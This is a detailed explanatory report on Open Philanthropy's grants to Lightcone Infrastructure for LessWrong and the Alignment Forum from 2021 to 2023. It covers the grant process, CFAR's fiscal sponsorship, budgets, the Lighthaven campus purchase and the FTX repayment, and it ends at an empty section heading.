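# Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone Infrastructure for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, 2021 to 2023

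## Who gave the money, and who received it?

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed $7.92 million in grants to Lightcone Infrastructure between May 2021 and October 2023. Lightcone is a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, that was called the LessWrong team until October 2021. It runs LessWrong, a public forum and community blog on reasoning, decision-making and the risks of AI, and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend.

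Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, named three large funders in the 2024 donation appeal *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the FTX Future Fund. SFF is a grant programme funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The crypto exchange FTX financed the Future Fund, which supported Lightcone in 2022 and ended when the exchange collapsed that November.

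### How an Open Philanthropy grant worked

Most of the money that Open Philanthropy directed came from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation, Good Ventures, held the money but had no full-time staff to decide where it should go, and relied on Open Philanthropy and the charity evaluator GiveWell for that. In 2023 the foundation paid out $575 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and only about $4 million on other grants of its own. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* also lists Tuna as chair and Moskovitz as a member of the board of the company that employs its grantmakers.

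Open Philanthropy had no standard application form. A grant usually began with a phone call of about an hour, in which a staff member, the "grant investigator", discussed the outline of the project with the prospective grantee. The two then worked out the activities and budget. According to Open Philanthropy, a typical investigation took one to three months, though a small grant, or one to an organisation the staff knew well, could take a week or less. If the investigator found the case strong, they wrote it up for senior leadership, who discussed it and decided whether to give "conditional approval", often within two weeks.

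The public entries use the word "recommended" because Open Philanthropy generally did not pay grants itself. It sent a formal recommendation to an outside partner such as Good Ventures or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that holds funds for many donors. The partner then ran its own legal checks and made the final decision.

In these years that decision was close to a formality. Of the more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, over 99.5% went through, and most of the few that failed were cancelled at the grantee's request. In 2023, US non-profits other than universities waited a median of 25 days between conditional approval and payment. Recommendations up to 2023 can therefore reasonably be read as grants. However, Good Ventures kept the legal right to refuse, and it later stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone.

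After payment, the investigator checked in with the grantee about every six months, by phone or with a short form. For most grants, these check-ins replaced formal reports. A further grant required a new investigation, with more weight on what the grantee had done since the last one. Lightcone received several grants in a row, so Open Philanthropy's staff presumably reviewed its work several times in internal write-ups.

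The number of people who supported a given grant varied. Helen Toner's post *Our Grantmaking So Far* described the grantmaking system she then managed, and a March 2017 update to the post set out a "50/40/10 rule". Senior staff had to understand and support at least half of each programme officer's grantmaking. For up to 40% more, they only had to be able to easily imagine supporting the grant if they knew more about it. The officer could spend the last 10% at their own discretion, subject to some basic checks. If the rule still held in 2021, a listed grant is good evidence that one well-informed person thought it worth making, and weaker evidence that the whole organisation did.

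The same update explains why the public record is so thin. Open Philanthropy had stopped writing in detail about every grant. It would add "basic information" on almost all grants to a database, and write longer pieces only about those that were larger, more controversial or more interesting to its readers. Each database entry gives a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, along with a short paragraph. LessWrong's 2020 grant is listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", the programme for strengthening the field of people who work on such risks. Good Ventures published the same paragraph on its own site, in *LessWrong — General Support*, and added fields for the award date and purpose. Because the text is the same, the Good Ventures entry does not corroborate Open Philanthropy's. The investigator reviewed the text but did not write it, and LessWrong's staff also reviewed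 it before publication.

The series starts in April 2020, when Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 to LessWrong for general support. Claire Zabel investigated the grant. The money was for LessWrong.com and other sites and projects the team worked on for rationalists and effective altruists.

General support is a grant to an organisation as a whole, while a project grant must be spent on a stated piece of work. An organisation that receives general support decides how to divide the money among salaries, servers, new ventures and reserves, and can change the split after the money arrives. The funder may write down what it expects, as Open Philanthropy did when it described what the 2020 grant was "intended to support", but that wording is broad enough to cover most of what the team might have wanted to do. Outsiders therefore cannot trace a particular dollar to the forum rather than to another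 project, which limits what they can learn from the grant entries about a team whose work was about to change so much.

### The two websites

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong, turned mainly to writing fiction around 2013, and Scott Alexander, another of its best-known writers, started his own blog. The number and quality of posts fell, and by 2015 activity was a fraction of its peak, according to the history on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources). In 2017 Habryka founded the team that now runs LessWrong to revive the site, which relaunched late that year with new code and full-time staff. Its writers cover subjects from game theory to US shipping law, but AI and its effects on humanity's long-term future are the largest topic by a clear margin. By late 2024 Habryka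 put the traffic at around 20 million views a year from around 3 million users.

The same team built the Alignment Forum for a narrower purpose, to publish the core ideas of AI alignment so that anyone could learn and challenge them. Habryka wrote in his 2024 appeal that in 2017 an outsider could hardly learn the field from public writing. People learned the core ideas by talking with a few researchers, chiefly Paul Christiano and the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley. Some of the field's standard texts appeared only on the forum, including Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Habryka thinks that by 2020 a newcomer could find a way into the field with 20 to 30 hours of reading. He was raising money when he wrote this, but he also quoted Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, who in 2020 credited the forum with raising the field's teaching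 materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10.

### From the LessWrong team to Lightcone

The LessWrong team became Lightcone Infrastructure on 1 October 2021, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021). In the announcement, *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!*, Habryka wrote that he had spent the past year expanding the team's scope. He still thought the website was very important, but he no longer believed that keeping it healthy was enough, because much of what its readers did for the long-term future happened elsewhere. The old name had also made staff meetings hard to follow, because it referred both to the whole organisation and to the group within it that now ran the site.

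By then the work beyond the two forums was already considerable:

- Software for grantmaking, which the team had begun to build for Tallinn and SFF a little over a year before. It supports the "S-Process", a method for combining the judgements of many independent grant evaluators and funders, and had helped to distribute more than $30 million.
- Events. The team had helped to run dozens of online meetups during the pandemic and hundreds of in-person ones, and had just held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people whose work it thought important for preventing human extinction.
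- Help with building and running the EA Forum.
- A shared office in Berkeley, the Lightcone Offices, for organisations working on the long-term future. It opened in August 2021 and closed in March 2023.

The announcement also advertised jobs, which give an idea of where the organisation was heading. Habryka wanted one engineer for LessWrong, another for the S-Process, and a generalist for a new "campus team". He invited anyone with plans for a campus of 1,000 people to get in touch. Pay was to be about 30% below what a candidate could earn in industry, which in the San Francisco Bay Area still meant salaries from about $150,000 a year. At that rate, salaries alone for a team of ten would cost well over $1 million a year.

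Habryka explained in 2024 that the team of web developers went into property because users kept naming the same obstacles in interviews. They lacked collaborators and detailed feedback on their work, and more website features would do little about either. The end of pandemic restrictions looked like a good time to try something in person. After the shared office, the team bought a Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, for $16.5 million and spent roughly $6 million more renovating it. The hotel is now Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings. As Lightcone explained in *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, it rents the campus to a wide range of customers to cover running costs, and charges less for projects it considers good for the world.

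Good Ventures' *LessWrong — General Support (2021)*, the entry for May 2021, still uses the old name and repeats the 2020 description word for word. The shared office opened three months later. The money went to an organisation that was about to run that office and an events business, though a reader of the entry would think it was for a website and some related projects. The grant was for general support, so the change broke no condition mentioned in the entry.

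### Why the accounts are CFAR's

During these years Lightcone was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley charity formed in 2011 that teaches techniques for clearer thinking in four-day workshops. CFAR acted as Lightcone's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and holds money for a project without charitable status, pays the project's staff and bills, and includes the project in its own tax return. Lightcone and CFAR had separate leaders and made separate decisions, but they were legally one organization.

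CFAR's tax filings therefore describe much of Lightcone's work as CFAR's. According to the programme description reproduced in Cause IQ's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, CFAR hosts LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, does most of its research under the "lightcone" brand, and acquired the Rose Garden Inn in 2022. Cause IQ also lists a $500,000 grant to CFAR from Good Ventures for "Lightcone Project and Team". It lists another $350,000 from Good Ventures only as "General Support", so that money could have been for Lightcone or for CFAR's own programmes.

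The payroll is mixed in the same way. For 2023, ProPublica's *Center For Applied Rationality* lists eight people with the title "Team Lead", Habryka among them, and these are Lightcone's staff. CFAR's own president, Anna Salamon, drew $23,482 that year, less than any of the eight. The totals show how far the sponsored project came to outweigh its sponsor:

| Year | CFAR revenue | CFAR expenses | CFAR total assets |
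|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2.3 million | $2.0 million | $3.4 million |
| 2021 | $4.5 million | $3.6 million | $4.4 million |
| 2022 | $11.6 million | $10.2 million | $26.1 million |
| 2023 | $9.1 million | $9.4 million | $28.0 million |

The jump in assets in 2022 is consistent with the purchase of the hotel. CFAR's liabilities rose by about $20 million that year, so most of the price was probably borrowed. All of these figures include more than Lightcone's finances, so at best they give a rough upper limit on its income, assuming all its money passed through CFAR.

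Lightcone had become a separate charity by 2024. In his appeal that November, Habryka called it a registered 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities. Charity Navigator's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* lists it under its own tax number, and Impala's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* uses the new charity's tax return for the calendar year 2024. The exact date is less clear. Lucido Data's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc* gives figures only for 2024 (revenue of $1.6 million and assets of $792,000), which suggests that the new charity did little before then.

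Not everything moved from CFAR to Lightcone at once. CFAR still reported $23 million in assets for 2024, according to Lucido Data's *Center for Applied Rationality*, so the campus had probably stayed on its books. The 2021 to 2023 grants came before the move and almost certainly reached Lightcone through CFAR, whichever name the database lists under "organization".

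## What do the grant entries say?

Open Philanthropy published three entries for these years, which cover five grants. It labelled all of them "general support".

| Award month | Recipient as named | Amount | Duration | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | LessWrong | $460,000 | Not stated | LessWrong.com and the team's other "community websites and projects" |
| September 2022 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $4,500,000 (two grants) | Two years | Projects on human rationality and the long-term future, such as the Lightcone Offices and the LessWrong forum |
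| October 2023 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $2,960,000 (two grants) | Two years | $2,590,000 for LessWrong and "exploratory work on new projects"; $370,000 as an "exit grant" for other work |

Open Philanthropy's 2022 total is almost ten times its May 2021 grant of $460,000, which was about 50% larger than the $300,000 it gave in April 2020. Only the May 2021 entry predates the team's change of name that autumn. In the later entries, Open Philanthropy mentions LessWrong as part of Lightcone's work but does not say that the team used to go by that name. It noted in 2021 that the grant followed its April 2020 support, and in 2023 it referred back to September 2022, but the 2022 entry does not mention an earlier grant. Anyone who searches only for "Lightcone Infrastructure" will find $7.46 million in grants and miss the $460,000 from 2021.

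The 2022 and 2023 grant periods probably overlapped by about eleven months, because two years from September 2022 would end in September 2024, and Open Philanthropy recommended the next pair of grants in October 2023. Spread evenly, the 2022 money comes to $2.25 million a year and the 2023 money to $1.48 million. These figures are rough because the entries give no start dates or payment schedule, and "over two years" could describe two grants that ran side by side or one after the other.

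### May 2021: a website and related projects

Open Philanthropy reused its description from 2020, which does not mention AI, catastrophic risk or the long-term future. Good Ventures added only that the money was for general support. Neither entry includes a duration, so the best clue to how long the money was meant to last is the 16-month gap before the next grants.

None of the three entries mentions AI or the Alignment Forum by name. The 2021 entry would have covered the forum under the team's other websites, and the 2022 entry under its projects for the long-term future. In the 2023 grants, the money for LessWrong probably covered the Alignment Forum too, because the same team ran both, but the forum could also fall under "other work". The entries therefore don't show how much Open Philanthropy spent specifically on discussion of alignment research.

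### September 2022: the offices and the forum

By September 2022 Open Philanthropy was describing Lightcone's purpose much more broadly, as "improving human rationality and the long-term future", with the Lightcone Offices and the LessWrong forum as examples of its work. The entry gives only the total for the two grants, so it doesn't show whether one paid for the offices and the other for the forum. The grants could just as well have differed in length or in who paid them.

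Funding shared workspace was ordinary for Open Philanthropy at the time. A month earlier, it had recommended $8.875 million for a co-working space in Harvard Square run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA).

The entry does not mention the Rose Garden Inn, which the team bought that year. Habryka later wrote that about $3 million of the renovation money came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. He did not say which Open Philanthropy grant it came from, but his remark suggests that general support could fund projects well outside those in the public description.

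The two public versions of the 2022 entry also differ on the grants' aim. According to Good Ventures, the grants belonged to the focus area of "growing and empowering the EA community". The sentence on Open Philanthropy's page is the same except for its ending, which refers instead to the community of people who work on reducing global catastrophic risks.

The likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy renamed the programme. Around the time of the grants, it filed them under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Open Philanthropy later changed the name to "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" and applied it to old grants as well. For example, its list of grants to CFAR shows the new name beside a grant from 2016. Good Ventures probably kept the original sentence while Open Philanthropy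 updated its own. If so, the two funders did not disagree about what the money was for, and the version about the effective altruism (EA) community better reflects how Open Philanthropy described the grants when it made them.

### Why the Lightcone Offices closed

One of the two projects in the entry, the Lightcone offices, closed six months after the 2022 grants. On 26 January 2023 Ben Pace, a member of the Lightcone team, told the people working there that the last day would be 24 March. Habryka and Pace's *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) contains the explanations they gave to users.

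Habryka and Pace estimated that 500 to 600 people had used the offices, counting guests and party visitors. The organisations FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. The offices did not close for lack of users. Lightcone had originally planned to move the whole operation to the Rose Garden Inn, but Habryka decided on a clean break, and Pace agreed.

Habryka's main reason was that he had lost confidence in the people and organisations the offices served. The case for the offices had assumed that the existing network of effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, which would make helping all of them work faster a very good use of money. Habryka had doubted that assumption for some time, and the collapse of FTX, whose founder was a prominent effective altruist, deepened his doubt. By January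 he thought building things for this network was likely enough to be harmful that he could no longer justify the effort and money.

He had set out many of his worries in October 2022, before FTX collapsed and only a month after Open Philanthropy's grants. Some concerned AI research itself:

- He thought that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's ratings of their answers, made unsafe systems look safe and drew more investment into AI.
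- Talk of the risks from advanced AI seemed to have made people race towards it, and people who worried about those risks had done a large share of the work that brought it closer.
- Much of what went by the name of alignment research looked to him like ordinary work on making AI more capable.

Habryka also feared that by founding the offices he had entrenched a social hierarchy with little connection to anything he cared about. He had given in to pressure to keep out interesting but socially awkward people, and now thought this was "probably a terrible mistake". He acknowledged that his mood might have a less flattering explanation, that his surroundings had become more professional and he missed how they used to be.

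Pace shared the distrust, but he also had practical complaints. The team now had two sites, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of each week at a site to understand how it was working. An office was hard to experiment with because once people had desks, the team's job was mostly to stay out of their way. Participants in SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had each come for two and a half months. Pace would rather have met such people at a four-day workshop and then invested in a few of them. He had also seen few new projects start between people who did not already know each other well.

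Lightcone chose whom to invite to its office partly by their standing among effective altruists, and one sign of good standing was major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Pace wrote that this criterion had dominated many of his choices over the previous year and increasingly let in people whose ethics and work he had no particular reason to trust. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants thus helped determine who was invited to an office it was paying for.

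Money seems to have played little part in the decision. When a reader asked about the cost in the comments, a member of the team replied that it had not mattered much. The reply was almost certainly by Pace, since the writer speaks for the team and refers to Habryka in the third person. He expected that Open Philanthropy had thought the offices worth the price and would have kept paying it. He was well placed to know, but he was guessing at the funder's views, and there is nothing about this in Open Philanthropy's entries.

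In the same exchange, Pace still thought the offices had been worth running in their last six months and mainly wanted to do something better with the time, while Habryka was asking whether the offices did any good at all.

In early 2025 a reader asked why Lightcone was raising money for Lighthaven, another physical space, if it had closed its offices as possibly harmful. Habryka answered that Lighthaven charges most of its users, which makes people less inclined to flatter their hosts, and that it mostly hosts programmes and events. Only 10 to 20 people were there permanently, including Lightcone's own staff, compared with more than 100 who had more or less permanent access to the old offices. He said he felt good about supporting everyone in the smaller group, but would have felt conflicted at best about supporting everyone in the larger one.

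### October 2023: a grant to continue and a grant to leave

The October 2023 entry does not mention the offices, which had closed with about 18 months left in the 2022 grant's two-year term. The entries do not show what happened to any money meant for the offices, but Lightcone could presumably spend it on other things because the grants were for general support.

This time Open Philanthropy published how the money was divided. It put $2.59 million, seven-eighths of the total, towards LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an exit grant, a final grant for work the funder does not plan to keep supporting. Exit grants give recipients time to find other donors or wind the work down.

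There appears to be no public definition of the "other work". It probably wasn't the offices, which had been shut for seven months. That leaves the Lighthaven campus, the S-Process software for SFF, and events. If the exit grant was meant for the campus, by far the most expensive of these, $370,000 would have covered only a small part of the cost of a $16.5 million property and its renovation. The "new projects" are equally undefined, and the phrase is a little surprising next to an exit grant. Open Philanthropy was ending its support for some of Lightcone's existing work while paying the same team to look for new projects, which suggests that it objected at this point to particular projects and not to the team.

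Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure — General Support (2023)* lists the purpose of the whole $2.96 million as general support, but its text divides the money between two kinds of work. The entries don't include the grant agreements, which would determine whether Lightcone had to follow that division. Even a strict division might have had less effect than it seems to, since every dollar Open Philanthropy gave for LessWrong freed a dollar of unrestricted donations for the campus.

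The smaller total is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had become less keen on Lightcone, because a large expense had disappeared in the meantime. The exit grant is better evidence, since it shows that by October 2023 Open Philanthropy had decided to stop supporting at least part of Lightcone's work, about a year before its funding for the rest ran into trouble. The LessWrong funding was not labelled as an exit grant, so a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected it to continue, though Open Philanthropy had not promised that.

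### No reasons and no names

The entries explain what Lightcone did but not why Open Philanthropy thought the work was worth funding. They also do not name the staff member who investigated the grants, although Open Philanthropy had named one for LessWrong in April 2020.

Open Philanthropy could publish much more about a grant when it chose to, as it did when it recommended $1,035,000 over two years to CFAR in 2016. It wrote a full account of its reasoning because many of its supporters knew CFAR. The page lists Nick Beckstead as the primary investigator and includes a yearly budget detailed enough to show half the salary of one new employee. The main reason given for the grant was that CFAR's workshops seemed to draw talented people into work on problems such as the risks of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also wrote that CFAR's management and operations were "below the standards that we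 normally expect from our grantees", and that its workshops might mainly attract people with no background in AI.

The 2016 page also listed what CFAR should achieve before a renewal, including better accounts, published figures on its impact and quarterly updates to supporters, so an outsider could later check whether CFAR had done these things. The 2022 grants to Lightcone were more than four times as large, but their entry is only three sentences long and sets no goals. Readers can't tell from it whether Lightcone met the funder's expectations in the year before the exit grant.

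### Did any grants go through CFAR?

CFAR was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, so Open Philanthropy might have listed further money for the team under CFAR's name, but its list of grants to CFAR as of November 2025 gives little sign of this. The list has seven grants totalling $4.3 million, and none has LessWrong or Lightcone in its title. The only one from 2021 to 2023 was $700,000 in 2022 for SPARC, a summer programme for mathematically gifted high school students.

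Cause IQ lists $500,000 from Good Ventures for "Lightcone Project and Team" among CFAR's income. This matches none of the amounts in the three entries. It may be one of the two grants from 2022, whose separate sizes are unknown, or a single instalment of a larger grant. In either case, the $7.92 million total already includes it. It could also be a payment that Open Philanthropy never listed, in which case the true total is a little higher.

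## How large a share of Lightcone's budget did the grants make up?

Open Philanthropy gave between 33% and 43% of the donations Lightcone received from 2021 to 2023. The share was lowest in 2021 and highest in 2022, when it approached half. These figures are estimates. Lightcone's accounts were part of CFAR's, so most of the detail comes from forum comments by Habryka, who was often raising money when he wrote them. CFAR's tax returns provide only a rough check.

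In June 2023, Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* that Open Philanthropy was "our largest funder" and that Tallinn, who gave through SFF, was the second biggest. This was after the $4.5 million in grants from 2022 but four months before Open Philanthropy recommended its last grants.

### Donations year by year

The best evidence is for 2022. When a forum reader asked where Lightcone got its money, Habryka listed its income for that year:

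- $4.5 million from Open Philanthropy, in August
- $4 million from the FTX Future Fund, in three payments
- $1 million from SFF, in November
- $3.3 million from Tallinn, as a loan for construction

Without the loan, which Lightcone has to repay, the list comes to $9.5 million. Open Philanthropy gave 47% of that, the Future Fund 42% and SFF 11%. Tallinn also lent $16.5 million for the purchase of the Rose Garden Inn. Habryka left that loan out because it all went straight into the property. If both loans counted as income, Open Philanthropy's share would fall to 15%.

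The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) reported $11.1 million in contributions in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022. Habryka's total fits that figure, leaving about $1.6 million for gifts to CFAR's own programmes and from Lightcone's smaller donors. The months in his list are less reliable. He dated one FTX payment to November, but a reader who had looked at FTX's later legal complaint found no transfer in it after 3 October. Habryka replied that the reader's timeline was roughly right and that all the money had arrived in 2022.

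In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) was a much larger donor than Open Philanthropy. Its *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) includes $1,055,000 from Jaan Tallinn to LessWrong, with CFAR as the receiving charity. Tallinn gave another $380,000 later that year, according to the *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), and a smaller donor, the Casey and Family Foundation, also supported Lightcone. Tallinn's two grants totaled about three times Open Philanthropy's $460,000.

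Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) gives the $2.96 million total for 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes a round in which six people advised Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. Lightcone's grant in that round was $1,733,000, according to the forum post *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (2023). Habryka later thanked several individuals for gifts in 2023: $1 million each from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb, another crypto entrepreneur; $100,000 from Scott Alexander; and $50,000 from Patrick LaVictoire. Habryka's statement is the only evidence for these gifts.

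| Year | Open Philanthropy | Other identified donations | Share of identified donations | Share of all CFAR's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.46 million | $1.44 million | 24% | 11% |
| 2022 | $4.50 million | $5.00 million | 47% | 40% |
| 2023 | $2.96 million | $3.88 million | 43% | 35% |
| Total | $7.92 million | $10.32 million | 43% | 33% |

Both percentages are Open Philanthropy's share. The first is probably too high, because the total leaves out gifts from Lightcone's other donors. The second uses CFAR's reported contributions, as given by ProPublica. It is probably too low, because those contributions include gifts for CFAR's own work. In the first half of 2021, for example, Tallinn gave CFAR a separate $1,207,000. Without that gift, Open Philanthropy's minimum share for 2021 rises from 11% to 15%. The table also assumes that CFAR recorded each grant in the year Open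 Philanthropy recommended it.

These totals exclude money that Lightcone helped other people give away. Two readers of a draft of Habryka's June 2023 appeal could not see why Lightcone needed donations, since it had just announced Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to distribute $5 million within two months. Habryka explained that the money belonged to Tallinn and other funders, and that Lightcone only made recommendations.

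### What Lightcone spent

A reader of the same appeal asked to see Lightcone's accounts. Habryka replied with a breakdown of the past year's spending, which came to about $10.5 million:

| Item | Cost | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Campus renovation | $6.25 million | Building work, two core staff, and two contractors for nine months |
| Lightcone Offices and Lighthouses (rented housing) | $2.25 million | Running costs, half of one core staff member's time, and a contractor |
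| LessWrong | $1.2 million | Three core staff, a contractor, hosting, equipment and prizes |
| Overhead and other projects | $0.8 million | CFAR's services, legal costs, books, team retreats and part of Habryka's salary |

Habryka estimated that about $3.2 million of the renovation money added to the property's value, so the year's net cost was about $7.3 million. He warned that the figures were a poor guide to later years. FTX had supported much of the spending, and he thought the renovation cost should be spread over five to seven years.

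Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants came to $2.25 million a year, which is 21% of Lightcone's gross spending in this period, or 31% of its net spending. The share is similar, at 25%, when calculated from the Center for Applied Rationality's tax return. The Center reported $8.97 million in expenses for the "Lightcone project" in calendar year 2022, which was 88% of its total spending.

The grants look larger when compared with the cost of the two projects that Open Philanthropy used as examples in its description, the Lightcone Offices and LessWrong. At $2.25 million a year, the grants would have covered more than four-fifths of the cost of both, though Lightcone was free to spend the money elsewhere and did. The offices cost roughly $1.4 million a year, made up of about $70,000 a month in rent, $35,000 a month for food and drink, $5,000 a month for contractors and about $75,000 a year in staff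 time. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a WeWork, a flexible shared office, to open within three weeks and avoid a long lease. LessWrong cost another $1.2 million a year.

In June 2023 Habryka expected the coming year to be much cheaper. He forecast $1.6 million for nine salaries, $1 million for mortgage interest, $700,000 to finish the renovation, $600,000 for maintenance and supplies and $100,000 for software. He also expected $1 million from renting out the campus, for a net cost of $3 million. In 2024 he said costs had fallen overall from $8 million a year to $3 million.

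Lightcone depended on the October 2023 grants more than their size suggests. They come to $1.48 million a year, which is 49% of the $3 million forecast, or 37% of the $4 million that Lightcone expected to spend before rental income. Of this, about $1.3 million a year is for LessWrong and new projects, slightly more than LessWrong cost in the year to June 2023. The exit grant for Lightcone's other work comes to $185,000 a year, about 6% of the forecast.

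### Did the grants last two years?

These annual shares assume that Lightcone received and spent the money evenly, which it almost certainly did not. If it had, the two pairs of grants would together have brought in $3.73 million a year while they overlapped, until around September 2024. That is more than Lightcone's entire forecast budget, so it should have ended the period with a comfortable reserve, but in November 2024 it had about $200,000 in the bank.

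Lightcone seems to have spent the first grants quickly. Habryka counted the full $4.5 million as income for 2022, and wrote that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023, after paying for the renovation, and stayed in the red until around the third quarter. If the whole sum arrived in 2022, Lightcone spent money meant for two years in roughly six months, along with most of its other income.

Another possibility is that Open Philanthropy's partners paid in instalments, with the second arriving in the summer of 2023, which would help explain why Lightcone's finances recovered then. The tax returns don't rule this out. US charities normally record a firm promise of money as income when the donor makes it, even if the cash comes later, so the contributions CFAR reported for 2022 don't show when the money was paid. At the end of that year, CFAR had $4.7 million in assets other than land, buildings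 and equipment. This included its own money but could also have included an unpaid instalment.

Cause IQ lists $4,153,800 to CFAR from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, one of Open Philanthropy's partners. Together with the $500,000 from Good Ventures for the Lightcone project, that comes to slightly more than $4.5 million. The two 2022 grants may therefore have been $4 million from the community foundation and $500,000 from Good Ventures, with the remaining $153,800 coming from the community foundation's other donors. But Cause IQ gives no years for these payments, and the match could be a coincidence.

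At the end of 2023, CFAR had $5.1 million in cash and no grants left to collect, according to Intellispect, a site that republishes tax data. Open Philanthropy's partners had therefore almost certainly paid the 2022 grants in full by then. They had probably paid the October 2023 grants too, unless the second year's money was conditional and so not yet recorded in CFAR's accounts. Habryka's account also supports early payment. He wrote in November 2024 that Lightcone was no longer getting any money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures, although the two-year period of the last grants had almost a year to run.

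On this reading, the 2023 grants lasted about a year, because $2.96 million would cover about one year of a $3 million annual budget. "Over two years" was at most the funder's plan, and shares by year of receipt better show Lightcone's dependence. By that measure, Open Philanthropy provided 40% to 47% of donations in 2022, compared with 21% to 31% if the grant is spread over two years and measured against spending.

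### Who paid for Lighthaven?

Tallinn's loans paid for most of the campus. Lightcone completed the purchase of the Rose Garden Inn on 4 November 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. The hotel had about 20,000 square feet of interior space. It was run-down, with far more water and mould damage than Habryka had expected. He later said the cost of the renovation was at around the 85th percentile of his estimates.

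Habryka put the total renovation cost at $7 million to $8 million. About $3.5 million of that came from Tallinn's mortgage, and roughly $3 million came largely from SFF and Open Philanthropy. Those two amounts add up to about $6.5 million, which is close to the figure of about $6 million that he gave elsewhere. The higher total fits if it also includes $1.2 million for a neighbouring building. Even if Open Philanthropy had provided the whole $3 million, it would have paid for only about an eighth of the $24 million that Lightcone spent on the hotel, the renovation and the neighbouring building, though this would have used two-thirds of its 2022 grants to Lightcone.

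The loans also added a large fixed cost. CFAR's mortgage debt was $20.9 million at the end of 2022 and $21.9 million a year later, according to tax data on Intellispect. The increase is close to the $1.09 million in interest CFAR recorded for 2023, so Lightcone may have added much of that interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. In June 2023 Habryka wrote that most of the money he was raising would go to obligations such as interest and possible claims from FTX's creditors. In the worst case, Lightcone would default on the loan and sell the hotel.

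Habryka valued the renovated campus at about $20 million, roughly the size of the mortgage, but thought a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million. By late 2024 the campus had lost about $1.5 million in operating costs.

Rental income grew quickly, though. CFAR reported $19,000 in 2022 and $457,000 in 2023, and Habryka put the campus's 2024 revenue at about $1.8 million, compared with the $1 million he had projected. Upkeep was also twice the projection, at $1.6 million. After paying $1 million in interest, the campus was still about $800,000 short. Habryka expected it to break even in 2025.

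### The FTX repayment

FTX had been one of Lightcone's largest sources of income, and after it collapsed, Lightcone faced the possibility of having to return some of the money. When a company goes bankrupt, its creditors can sometimes recover gifts it made shortly beforehand (clawback). In his forecast for the year from June 2023, Habryka allowed between nothing and $4 million for this. He thought Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million, but was much less sure what it owed legally.

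Lightcone could not hand back the FTX money because it had spent or committed all of it by the time the fraud came to light. In 2023, Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined to give anything for that purpose. SFF did not specify whether its grant could go towards a settlement, but the grant was barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities.

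FTX's bankruptcy estate later sued Lightcone. Habryka had left some of the estate's messages unanswered in 2023 on lawyers' advice, and came to think the advice was a mistake. Lightcone settled in 2024, returning about half of what it had received from FTX, and spent roughly another 15% on legal fees. If FTX gave $4 million, as in Habryka's list for 2022, Lightcone kept about $1.4 million after the repayment and fees. Subtracting the repayment alone raises Open Philanthropy's share of identified donations from 2021 to 2023 from 43% to about 49%.

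Tallinn and SFC, an organisation linked to SFF, provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future grants. Tallinn would withhold half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until the withheld money added up to $1.29 million. SFF was already hard for Lightcone to rely on, because about half of its evaluators had usually recused themselves from Lightcone's applications, often over friendships with the staff.

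### Lightcone's budget after the grants

In November 2024 Habryka forecast annual costs of $4.45 million. The largest items were $2.6 million for the campus, including interest, and $1.4 million for six core staff. He guessed the staff would spend about 65% of their time on LessWrong. He expected $2.55 million in income from the campus, which left $1.9 million to raise in an ordinary year. For the next twelve months he needed about $3 million, because Lightcone had postponed a $1 million interest payment from November to March.

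Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had kept only a sixth of its 2022 funding, because two of its three large funders were gone and repaying Tallinn's advance would take half of what came from the third, SFF. His estimate assumes the three funders gave equal amounts, but in his list for 2022, Open Philanthropy and FTX provided 89% of the donations. Half of SFF's contribution that year would have been about 5% of the total. Lightcone had raised just over $2.1 million when the appeal closed in January 2025.

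## Why did the funder's staff value the work, and why did the grants stop?

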